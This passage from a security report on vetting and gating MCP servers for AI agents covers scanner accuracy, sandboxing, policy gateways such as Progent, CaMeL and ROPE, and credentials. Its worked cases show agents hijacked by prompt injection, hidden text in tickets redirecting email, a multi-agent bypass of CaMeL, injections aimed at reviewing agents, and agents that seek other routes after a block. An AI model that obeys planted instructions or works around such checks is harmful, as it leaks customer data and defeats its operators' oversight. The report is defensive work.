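In *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure*, Kennedy (2026) advises companies to list every MCP server they run, with its permissions and the outside data that reaches it, because developers often install servers without a security review. The list should also show which servers share an agent. Cyata's attack on Anthropic's Git server needed a second tool that could write files, so someone reviewing the Git server alone would have underestimated the danger. The shop's list would show that the parcel server's descriptions will enter the context of an agent that can email customers.

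The next step is to check that the publisher is who the shop thinks it is. The simplest test, which postmark-mcp would have failed, is whether the company's own documentation links to the package. Signatures and provenance records give stronger evidence. A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key released a file and that nobody has altered it since. A provenance record identifies the source code and the build process that produced a package. Without one, the shop could read harmless code on GitHub and then install something different from npm.

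Docker signs the local servers it builds for its catalogue and records their provenance. Each server's image (a packaged copy, ready to run) carries the ID of its source commit, and users can check Docker's signature on the image with a short command. These checks establish where the code came from, but a malicious developer can sign a malicious package, and its provenance record will be accurate. Docker also marks each server as coming from a known publisher or from the community. That label helps against impersonators, but a well-known publisher's code can still be insecure. Anthropic's Git server, for example, had three serious flaws.

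Many users rely on popularity instead, usually the number of stars on GitHub. Kraishan tested this in the registry census and found practically no correlation between a server's stars and the number of problems a scanner reported. A statistical model that also took account of code size, age and maintenance did find a modest effect. Each unit of log stars multiplied the odds of a high-severity finding by 0.78. The logarithm is the natural one, so a unit means roughly 2.7 times as many stars. A server with 1,000 stars is about 6.9 units above one with none:

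$$0.78^{6.9} \approx 0.18$$

Its odds are therefore about a fifth of those of an otherwise identical server without stars. But popular servers tend to be larger, and each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the file count multiplied the odds by 1.94, partly because a scanner has more text to match. The full model explained little of the difference between servers (a pseudo-R² of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Nearly half of the scanned servers had no stars, so star counts are no use for judging them.

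A popular server can also have an elementary flaw. Kennedy describes Framelink's server for the design program Figma. The server had over 10,000 stars and 600,000 downloads, but one of its functions put unchecked text into a shell command.

In the third step, a dependency checker compares the versions in the lock file with public lists of known flaws. A match is usually correct, but it doesn't show that an attacker can reach the flaw. The checker also passes a hijacked release until somebody reports it.

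### How a scanner's errors distort a count

A source scanner searches a server's code for signs of mistakes. Few studies measure a scanner's precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Kraishan's census does, and it illustrates how much precision matters.

The scanner applied 31 text patterns, grouped into eight kinds of flaw, to code from 14,353 servers. It read at most 40 files per repository and skipped tests and demonstrations. It reported 4,719 findings on 2,183 servers. Kraishan then drew 42 findings for each kind of flaw and judged them by hand, counting any undecidable case as a false alarm. (There were seven kinds to judge, since the scanner had found no tool poisoning.)

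| Flaw | Precision | Servers flagged | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 0.93 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Caller's credential forwarded to another service | 0.79 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Open to the network without authentication | 0.71 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Web requests to unchecked addresses | 0.71 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.38 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
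| Excessive permissions | 0.24 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Command injection | 0.17 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

The scanner did well on flaws visible in the text, such as a dependency without a fixed version. Command injection depends on where a value comes from and whether anything checks it before it reaches the shell, and the scanner can't trace that by matching text patterns.

The correction multiplies the observed rate by the precision. The scanner flagged 1,373 servers as open to the network, and 30 of the 42 findings that Kraishan checked were real:

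$$\frac{1373}{14353} \times \frac{30}{42} = 6.83\%$$

For command injection, it flagged 152 servers, but only 7 of the 42 findings were real:

$$\frac{152}{14353} \times \frac{7}{42} = 0.18\%$$

The correction reduced the count from 152 servers to about 25. Command injection had looked more common than forwarded credentials, but after the correction it was only a third as common. The share of servers with any high-severity flaw fell from 11.14% to roughly 7.6%.

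The corrected figures are uncertain too. With only 42 findings of each kind, the true rate of command injection could plausibly be between 0.09% and 0.32%. One person also made all the judgements.

The correction also removes false alarms without adding the flaws that the scanner missed. To estimate those, Kraishan read 120 files with no findings and discovered a real problem in two (1.7%). The census covered 248,817 files, so if the 120 were typical, about 4,000 of the unflagged files contain a problem, which is close to the total number of findings the scanner reported. An estimate based on two files is very rough, but the scanner may have missed more real flaws than it found.

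Kraishan concludes that a company can let the scanners' precise checks block a release automatically. For command injection warnings, Kraishan recommends having another program trace whether an argument reaches the shell, as VIPER-MCP does, before asking a person to review them.

### Five scanners on the same 100 servers

Zha and colleagues also ran four other scanners on the 100 servers they had used to check SCAN-MCP by hand. Semgrep matches code against fixed rules, while Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model. Cisco's MCP Scanner, in the mode they chose, checked whether each tool's code matched its description. The fourth was the language model that SCAN-MCP uses for most of its reasoning, given the whole repository. Analysts then tried to reproduce the reported effects on an isolated machine.

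| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision | SCAN-MCP's confirmed flaws that it missed | Its confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% | 124 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19.15% | 102 | 5 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 36.65% | 97 | 43 |
| Language model alone | 126 | 64 | 50.79% | 104 | 44 |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 82.67% | – | – |

SCAN-MCP was the most precise scanner and confirmed the most flaws, but it missed between 44 and 92 that others found. The exact number is unknown because the 43 flaws that only AI-Infra-Guard found in its comparison may overlap with the 44 that the language model found. Each missed flaw involved only one tool. SCAN-MCP therefore found between 53% and 70% of the single-tool flaws confirmed by at least one of the five scanners, and the number that all five missed is unknown.

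Some of these misses came from the filters that make SCAN-MCP more precise. With the filters off, it produced 519 reports instead of 150, and analysts confirmed 168 instead of 124. The filters spared the analysts 369 reports but discarded 44 real flaws. That is reasonable for somebody scanning 10,000 servers, but the shop has only one server to approve and would do better to read the extra reports.

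The false alarms had different causes. Semgrep flagged dangerous functions that an attacker could not reach. AI-Infra-Guard treated ordinary error messages as leaks. The language model, used alone, proposed chains of tools that were not connected to each other. Running two scanners that work differently is therefore more useful than running two similar ones, although someone then has to sort through more reports.

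One weakness of this comparison is that SCAN-MCP's developers ran it themselves. They also counted a report as unconfirmed if they lacked an account or service needed to try it, so some of the "false" reports may be real. Cisco's 0% is based on only two reports. In Sun and colleagues' test, Cisco's scanner flagged about a quarter of the safe servers, so its results depend heavily on the test and the settings.

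A second language model can check the first one's reports, but many false reports can still get through. Oliveira and Fiser reviewed by hand 438 reports that had passed two AI checks, the second by a different model, and found that only 93 (21.2%) were real. More than half of the 438 failed because the second model had ignored the surrounding code or the way people use the server. Nobody reviewed the 1,849 reports that this model rejected, so the number of real flaws among them is unknown.

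Scanners that look for malice have an even harder task. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested several on skills from sources that had played no part in training:

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Simple classifier trained on word counts | 95.6% | 62.4% |

The classifier in the last row is less useful than it looks because malicious skills are rare. If 300 of a marketplace's 100,000 skills were malicious, about the rate that *MalSkills* reported, the classifier would catch 287 of them but also flag about 62,000 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to read more than 200 flagged skills to find each malicious one.

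A clean scan is also weak evidence that a tool is safe. Xiong and Zhang had people judge a sample of cases. After weighting, about 24% of the cases that none of ClawHub's three scanners had flagged still needed attention.

### Why published rates range from under 1% to over 40%

Companies that sell security products, journalists and researchers often quote a percentage of MCP servers with command injection. These percentages measure quite different things:

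| Source | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Equixly's *MCP Servers* (2025) | 43% | "Tested implementations", number not given |
| Kennedy | 34% of 2,614 | Servers that use functions associated with command injection |
| Padilla | 9.2% of 414 | Automatic findings on live servers, including SQL injection |
| Kraishan, observed | 1.06% of 14,353 | Matches with text patterns in source code |
| Kraishan, corrected | 0.18% of 14,353 | The same, after removing estimated false alarms |
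| Sun and colleagues | Under 0.3% of 39,884 | Flaws of three kinds that a real agent could trigger |

The 43% comes from a blog post by Equixly, a company that sells security testing. The post gives neither the number of servers nor the method. It lists 43% for command injection, 30% for unrestricted web requests, 22% for path traversal and 5% for other problems, which add up to 100%. If these were shares of servers, every server would have had exactly one kind of flaw, which is hard to believe, so they are more likely to be shares of the flaws found. Yet Equixly (2026) repeated the 43% as the share of popular servers that contained command injection. The number is not a reliable rate of vulnerable servers.

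The 34% figure has a clear denominator, but it counts servers that use sensitive functions, whether or not they use them safely. It comes from Endor Labs, the security company that published Kennedy's article. The company's 82% figure for path traversal likewise counts servers that use file operations prone to that flaw. Neither figure measures how many developers were careless. The shop's repaired `export_report`, for example, could still count toward the 82% because it opens a file, even though it now checks the path.

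Researchers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Sun and colleagues exclude tools designed to run commands. Padilla's count of exposed tools includes 687 that appear to offer a shell. Zha and colleagues cite a terminal server with an unrestricted `execute_command` tool as a serious flaw. All three positions are defensible, since such a tool is dangerous on an open server but normal on a developer's own machine. However, a study that includes these tools will report far more command execution than one that excludes them.

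Missing logins cause a similar split. They are the largest category for both Padilla and Kraishan, while Oliveira and Fiser told their agent to ignore them because most MCP servers have no login. (The agent disregarded the instruction in 17% of cases.)

Results also depend on which servers a study examines. Kraishan's corrected figure for servers open to the network is 6.83%, and Zhou and colleagues measured 40.55%. Both figures can be right, because Zhou and colleagues looked only at live servers on the internet, while the registry includes many that run locally and never listen for connections.

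Some totals count reports instead of servers. SCAN-MCP's 27,123 reports, most of them unchecked, average almost three per server, but one server can have dozens and another none.

### Tool definitions and an extended bill of materials

In the fifth step, a reviewer connects to the running server, removes invisible characters from the definitions it sends, and reads them. The parcel server's description should contain nothing about email, and its tool should take little more than a parcel number. The reviewer then compares each definition with its handler, because a tool with a harmless description can still run harmful code.

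Many companies keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions. When a flaw in a package becomes public, they can search the list to see which programs contain that package. But the list doesn't show what a tool can do, such as send email to any address.

In April 2026, Hao and Tan proposed an extended version for MCP servers as part of their testing system, MCP Pitfall Lab. The extended version adds each tool's description and parameters, and marks the parameters that could do harm. It also records whether a tool reads protected data or can send data out, whether the server checks risky arguments, and whether it logs them. For `send_reply`, the record would mark `address` as high-risk and show whether the handler restricts it.

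The test used three servers, for email, documents and cryptocurrency, each in a flawed and a repaired version. The checks looked for four kinds of mistake, such as a risky parameter without restrictions. An ordinary component list revealed none of them. The extended record revealed all 12 real cases but also raised false alarms in 9 of the 12 cases where the mistake was absent.

The record also produces a risk score:

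$$\text{residual risk} = \text{exposure} \times (1 - \text{control coverage})$$

Exposure is a weighted count of sensitive functions, and control coverage is the share of that exposure that some safeguard addresses. The flawed email server had an exposure of 14 and a coverage of 0.25, so its residual risk was 10.5. The repairs raised the coverage to 0.70 and so cut the risk to 4.2. Across all three servers, the results were:

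| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, total | 27 | 16 |
| Exposure, average | 18.33 | 20.00 |
| Control coverage, average | 0.173 | 0.697 |
| Residual risk, average | 15.31 | 6.09 |

Exposure rose slightly because the repaired cryptocurrency server's record listed more sensitive functions. Hao and Tan chose the weights by hand, so the scores are useful for comparing two versions of one server but mean little as absolute numbers.

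A better score also did not guarantee fewer successful attacks. Hao and Tan attacked the servers through a real agent before and after the repairs. The success rate fell from 33.3% to 0% for email and from 75% to 50% for cryptocurrency, but it rose from 8.3% to 25% for documents, even though that server's residual risk had fallen from 15.75 to 5.40. The test had only 36 runs, so chance may explain the increase. Even so, a company that checked only the score would have had no reason to investigate the server further.

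### Running the server in a sandbox

The sixth step is to run the server on an isolated machine with fake customer records and fake keys. A tester calls every tool, alone and in likely sequences, and records which files the server opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. If the parcel server reads a private key or contacts a host unrelated to deliveries, the tester will see it even if the description looks innocent.

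Evidence from the kernel, the core of the operating system, can be far more informative than the tool definitions. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compared detectors on 1,871 sessions from a test of tampered MCP servers. Cisco's scanner, which applied fixed rules to the tools' manifests, flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of those in which none did, so it was no better than guessing. A small language model trained on kernel evidence flagged 99.3% of the sessions in which an attack took effect and no more than 5% of the others. The researchers set the model's threshold for flagging a session on the same sessions they tested, so it may perform worse elsewhere.

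A sandbox test reveals only what happens during the test. A malicious server can behave harmlessly until a certain date, or until it receives data that looks real. The harmless early versions of postmark-mcp would have passed. A tester would have caught version 1.0.16 only by examining an outgoing message as well as the network connections, and noticing the extra recipient.

### Approving one version and reviewing the next

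If the parcel server passes, the shop should record what it approved, including the package version and lock file, the hash of the tool definitions, the launch command, and the permissions the server received. The shop should review the server again if anything differs from this record.

A larger organisation can repeat reviews without starting from scratch each time, as Docker does for its catalogue. Every night, a program checks each server's source code for new commits and proposes an update. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex then review the update, write a report and label the risk. A critical finding blocks the update, while a high or medium one produces a warning.

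The reviewing agents are themselves exposed to prompt injection, because a malicious developer can put a comment in the code that tells them to approve it. Docker therefore runs them under tight restrictions:

- They receive a temporary copy of the code that they cannot change.
- They have no direct internet access.
- The keys for the AI services stay outside their container, and a separate program adds them to outgoing requests.
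- Docker keeps only two files from each review, the report and the list of labels, and deletes everything else.

These restrictions stop a manipulated agent from stealing keys or altering code, but it can still write a favourable report, so a person has to make the decision. In December 2025, people at Docker were reading the reports, but the company planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the system. A successful prompt injection could then get a malicious update into the catalogue without anyone reviewing it.

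By then, the reviews had found logic errors that affected security but no malicious code. Docker has not reported how many planted flaws its agents would catch, so it's unclear whether the servers contained no malicious code or the agents missed it.

A server's history of changes is only a limited guide to which servers need rechecking. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) analyzed 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry, taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Past changes did predict future ones, but only 5% of servers had ever changed their description before, and about half of all the servers that changed were new arrivals with no history.

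Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description, reviewing the description again whenever its hash changes, and regularly checking the whole catalogue. This would be manageable for a registry, since about 39 descriptions changed per day among some 19,000 servers in the last 30 days of the study.

Those descriptions are the registry's summaries, limited to 100 characters, so the shop has to hash the longer tool definitions separately. If the parcel server runs on the shop's own machine, the shop can also compare the code.

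## Checking each call between the model and the tool

A server that passed a review will still email the wrong person if a hijacked agent tells it to. A gateway can prevent this. It is a program between the host and the servers that inspects each tool call the model proposes and allows, changes or blocks it before it runs. The model's output cannot change the gateway's rules.

A rule in the agent's instructions lacks this property. The shop could tell its agent never to email outsiders, but the model would read that rule in the same context as an attacker's text. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends such instructions only as guidance for the model.

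### The path of one call

If the shop puts a gateway in front of its helpdesk server, each call goes through these steps:

1. The gateway identifies the user and the agent from a login, not from anything the model wrote.
2. It compares the tool's definition with the copy that the shop approved.
3. It checks the arguments against the shop's rules.
4. It makes a decision. The rule layer in *LivePI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, can allow a call, block it or hold it for a person to review.
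5. It forwards an allowed call to the server, and the handler runs.
6. It filters the result before the model reads it, for example by removing invisible characters.
7. It logs the caller, the tool, the decision and the reason.

The first step takes extra work because MCP does not by itself pass on the user's identity. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension of the protocol in which every operation carries a record of who is making the request, on whose behalf, and how risky it is.

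In the third step, the gateway should work out what the call would really reach, as the repaired `export_report` does with file paths. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) includes this among eight requirements for such checks. Another is that a person's approval can't replace a missing permission. If the shop's rules don't let an agent email outsiders, a support worker should not be able to override them by clicking "allow". An approval should also cover only one specific call, so that nobody can reuse it for another.

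Liu built these checks both as one central program and as a gateway working with a server. Both versions blocked all 18 scripted violations and let all 25 legitimate workflows finish. The central version added about 0.3 milliseconds to copying a file, so fixed checks don't have to slow an agent noticeably.

### A rule for `send_reply`

One of the earlier repairs removed the address from `send_reply` and let the handler look it up. The shop can't make that change on a server it doesn't control, but its gateway can enforce the same limit:

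```
tool:       send_reply
allow if:   address == open_ticket.customer_address
otherwise:  block, and answer "Replies go only to the customer on this ticket."
```

The shop's own software identifies the open ticket to the gateway, and the gateway takes the address from the customer's record. If the gateway took the address from the text of the ticket, an attacker could supply it.

Suppose ticket 4182 belongs to a customer whose recorded address is ana@example.com. The agent first answers honestly. In a second run, it obeys a hidden paragraph in the ticket:

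| | Honest call | Hijacked call |
|---|---|---|
| Address in the call | ana@example.com | drop@example.net |
| User and agent | Support worker's agent | Support worker's agent |
| Tool definition | Matches the approved copy | Matches the approved copy |
| Rule for the address | Satisfied | Violated |
| Decision | Allow | Block |
| What the model receives | Confirmation | The error message |

Only the rule for the address distinguishes the two calls. It has to compare the whole argument to Ana's address, because a rule that only checked whether the argument contained her address would accept a list with a second recipient.

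The rule ignores the text of the email, so the gateway also needs the earlier limit on `read_ticket`.

### Progent: rules written for each task

The helpdesk can use one fixed rule because every reply goes to the customer on the ticket. A general assistant may need to write to anyone, depending on the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write new rules for each task and ordinary code to enforce them.

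A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a fixed value, a numerical limit or a text pattern. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. It tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else. The rules can change during a task:

1. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first rules before the agent has read any outside text.
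2. After each tool call, the model judges whether the rules may need to change. It sees the call but not the result, so hostile text in the result can't influence this judgement.
3. If a change may be needed, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones did not.
5. Progent adopts narrower rules automatically. Wider ones need approval.

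If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow, Progent can adopt new rules $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. One task is to send a summary of recent emails over Slack, so the agent needs more tools, which someone has to approve. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow Slack messages only to that user, and this change needs no approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Following it would require adding the email tool, which the approver can refuse.

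The main test used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with attackers' instructions hidden in the data. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both reductions come from a deliberately permissive setting that approved every update that loosened the rules. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of the updates needed approval.

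Progent did less well when others ran it. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tried its automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B. They compared it with their own gateway, NOMOS, which turns a company's written policy into fixed rules:

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
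| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

The two gateways were tested on only 16 banking tasks, so the difference in how many tasks were completed could be due to chance. Progent's failures are more informative. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded against it, 12 exploited two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the payee, so rules written from the request could not restrict who got the money. NOMOS allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or paid before. That stopped every payment to the attacker's account in these tasks, but it also stopped a legitimate payment to a payee whose account number appeared only in the bill.

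### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. It uses two models, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues describe in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program, but it never receives what the tools return. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

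For ticket 4182, the program might be:

```python
ticket = read_ticket("4182")
answer = quarantined_model("Write a reply to this message", ticket.message)
send_reply(ticket.customer_address, answer)
```

The planning model has written all three lines before the server returns the ticket. A hidden paragraph can change the wording of `answer`, but it can't add a second `read_ticket` or change the recipient. In a longer program with branches, the data may determine which branch runs, but it can't create a new one.

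A fixed program is not enough if one of its steps takes an address from the customer's message. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The interpreter also tracks which values were used to compute each new one. Before each call, it checks the arguments' labels against a policy. The shop's policy could accept a recipient from the customer's record and refuse one from a message, even when both look equally plausible.

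According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero for some models in its developers' own tests. The share of tasks completed fell by 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations, and from 84% to 77% in the main one. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with CaMeL and GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as without a defence.

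CaMeL does worst when the steps depend on what the agent finds. If a user says "follow the instructions in John's email", the planning model can't write the program without seeing the email. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with four models on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require agents to change their plans as they work. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the models.

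The labels can also get lost. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that they disappear once a value enters a model's conversation. Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2:

1. A user asked the first agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack.
2. A second agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction to email them to an outside address.
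3. The first agent, still following its original program, put the summary into a request to a third agent.
4. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's words. Its planning model read the hidden instruction and added the email.

The three agents had no policy on recipients, and a fixed list of permitted addresses would have stopped the email. The researchers' own repair passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repair. Attacks therefore rarely got through the gap in those tests, although an attacker who knows about it can target it.

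### Successors that let the agent change its plan

ROPE, the system that Ma and colleagues built, keeps CaMeL's question about where a value came from but lets the agent plan freely. A model reads only the user's request and other trusted information. For each sensitive parameter, it chooses which sources may supply the value:

- the user's own request;
- a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, such as a verified email sender;
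- the user's protected records.

Before any call that changes something or sends data out, ordinary code checks that the value the model proposes appears in a permitted source. For `send_reply`, the address would have to appear in the customer's record.

On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced successful attacks from 49.6% to 0.3%. The agent completed 36.7% of its tasks with ROPE, 46.7% with no defence and 6.7% with Progent. Adapting the wording of attacks to ROPE barely helped them succeed, since rewording a message doesn't change who wrote it. Adaptive attacks are an important test because they broke eight defences in earlier work cited by *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), succeeding more than half the time against each.

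All four models in the ROPE study are old, and *AgentDyn* (2026) describes its own attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. *APPA* (2026) used more recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. APPA also tracks where information comes from and goes, but when it blocks a step, it gives the agent a permitted way to continue. The agents completed 88% to 90% of 200 simulated office tasks, and none of 600 attacks succeeded. Without the suggested ways to continue, GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 35%. Strict gateways may therefore reduce task completion in large part because they leave the agent stuck after a refusal.

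Some rules depend on more than one call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that records messages, calls and results, and applies rules to this history. Such a monitor could refuse to run a script that the agent had just written on a web page's instructions, whereas a filter that checks only the command's text would miss it.

### What gateways in use enforce

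Companies can already install gateways that are advertised as having many security features. *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists access control and central policies for Lasso Security's gateway, and approval steps for a product called MCP Guardian. These listings describe features and don't show how well they work in tests.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, tested seven widely used gateways with their default settings. Four of them, including LiteLLM and Amazon's AgentCore, showed the agent every available tool. The other three made the agent search for the tools it needed. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the averages were:

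| | Full list of tools | Search for tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Successful attacks in the user's own request | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Successful attacks through tools or outside data | 47.2% | 30.9% |

Searching helped because a malicious tool's text reached the model less often. It did little to stop hostile text in the data that legitimate tools returned. With Enkrypt's Secure MCP Gateway, which is sold as a security product, 38% of the attacks delivered through tools and data still succeeded. With the older GPT-5.1 the rate was 11.3%, mainly because the agent could hardly use the gateway and failed most of its ordinary tasks too.

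The results come from single runs, and the published comparison didn't include an agent without a gateway, so it can't show whether the first four gateways reduced attacks. It also doesn't cover the rules that a company could add. The four gateways that show a full list put the server's name in front of each tool's name, which prevents one server's `search` from replacing another's. But a company that installs a gateway and keeps the default settings should not expect a rule like the one for `send_reply`.

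### People approve by habit

A gateway can pass doubtful calls to a person, but people who see many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, close to the 93% that Parkinson and colleagues cited.

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Developers may be more careful with their own files, because the testers worked in a practice environment where a mistake had no consequences for them. However, the practice environment doesn't explain as easily why refusals declined within a session.

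*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 problems reported by real users. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request included no explanation of what the command would do. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) attributes some repeated approval to fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. Users who turn on automatic approval can still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned it on more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

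People seem to read a request more carefully when it covers a larger decision. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, though they may have been correcting the work more than checking its safety. The shop's gateway could approve or block ordinary replies automatically, with a support worker asked only about rare exceptions, such as an email to a supplier.

Anthropic uses another model to judge each action. In the experiment, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, though Anthropic ran the study to support its own product. It also commissioned an outside test of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check turned on. Only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. OpenAI's similar check made a clearer difference, reducing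 the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

A model can assess unusual cases that no rule covers, but it can also misjudge them. The fixed rule for `send_reply` never accepts a wrong address, no matter how persuasive the ticket is. The shop can use both, with the fixed rule overriding the model if they disagree.

### What gets past a gateway

A gateway can check the call but not what the handler does with it, so the rule for `send_reply` would not have stopped postmark-mcp from adding a hidden recipient. Liu's checks also depend on the tool's code accurately reporting what it does.

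A permitted call can also cause harm. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their standard tests. In 21 of them, the agent sent harmful content to a recipient it was allowed to contact. In one case, a user asked for a summary of an article for a colleague, and text in the article made the agent send the colleague a phishing link as well. Another 23 attacks needed no such call, because the harm was in the agent's answer to the user. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive value to be filled in from untrusted text.

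Private data can leave by the same route. Once the model has read a phone number, it can put it into any free-text argument, and a rule about the recipient won't stop it. Liu tested a stricter arrangement in which a protected read returns a reference to the data instead of the data. The agent can pass the reference to an approved tool but can't read or copy the data. This works only if the model has no other way to see the data. The helpdesk's model has to read a customer's message to answer it, but it could answer without seeing the phone number.

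Blocking one route may also send the agent to another. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal. If the shop restricts `send_reply` but not `fetch_page`, a hijacked agent can still send the data out through `fetch_page`. Similarly, Progent's proxy version can't check calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls never pass through the proxy.

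Someone also has to write the rules, and plausible rules can fail badly. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn an airline's written policy into rules, 37% of those rules could not work as written. One was meant to make the agent identify customers before doing anything, but it blocked the tools for identifying them. Automatic checks repaired or removed such rules. After that, the share of the agent's changes to bookings and other records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%.

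Other bad rules are logically sound but block legitimate work. Yu and colleagues found these by replaying recorded calls through the new rules. One rule would have blocked 95.9% of the calls to a tool in tasks the agent had completed correctly. The shop could test its own rule the same way, on last month's replies, before turning it on. The test would show whether the rule blocks replies to customers who write from a second address.

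Finally, attackers can target the gateway itself. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends sending all MCP traffic through a gateway, which makes the rules consistent but lets whoever controls the gateway read and alter every call. LiteLLM, one of the seven gateways in Zheng and colleagues' test, had the flaw that let ordinary users run commands on its machine. A gateway therefore needs the same review and timely updates as the servers behind it. Those servers should refuse connections from anywhere else, and the agent must not be able to edit the settings that send its calls through the gateway.

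## Keeping credentials and the host machine out of the tool's reach

A gateway checks the calls that reach the helpdesk server, but it can't monitor what the server's code does with the shop's database password and email key. If the code is malicious, or an attacker takes it over, the damage depends on which secrets and files the process can read and which network addresses it can contact. The shop can limit all of these, even for code it doesn't trust.

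### Where a server's keys usually are

A local server normally gets its keys from its launch entry:

```json
"helpdesk": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "example-helpdesk-server@1.4.2"],
  "env": { "DB_PASSWORD": "...", "EMAIL_KEY": "..." }
}
```

The host copies the values under `env` into the new process, and all the code in that process can read them. That includes the handler for `fetch_page`, which needs neither secret, and every package the server depends on. The settings file also stays on the laptop's disk, where the user's other programs, including other local MCP servers, can open it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many outside services don't support OAuth, so tools ask users for long-term API keys instead.

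Bishop Fox wrote a program that lists the credentials a local server could read on a developer's machine, including SSH keys, cloud and database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and tokens for automated build systems. A server without a sandbox can read all of these as soon as it starts, so moving the helpdesk's own keys elsewhere protects only some of the credentials a thief would want.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), written for the security company Astrix, estimates how common static keys are. Astrix collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each one's README file. About 53% of the servers relied on static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Another 26.4% mentioned credentials whose type the model couldn't identify. Of the API keys, 79% were passed to the server through environment variables.

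These percentages are rough. They cover about 3,600 servers rather than the 5,200 in the study's title, because about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server. READMEs can also be out of date, and Skverer thinks the model was often wrong about whether a server needed credentials at all. The main result is more reliable than the exact numbers, because static keys would still outnumber OAuth by 53% to 35% even if every unidentified case were OAuth.

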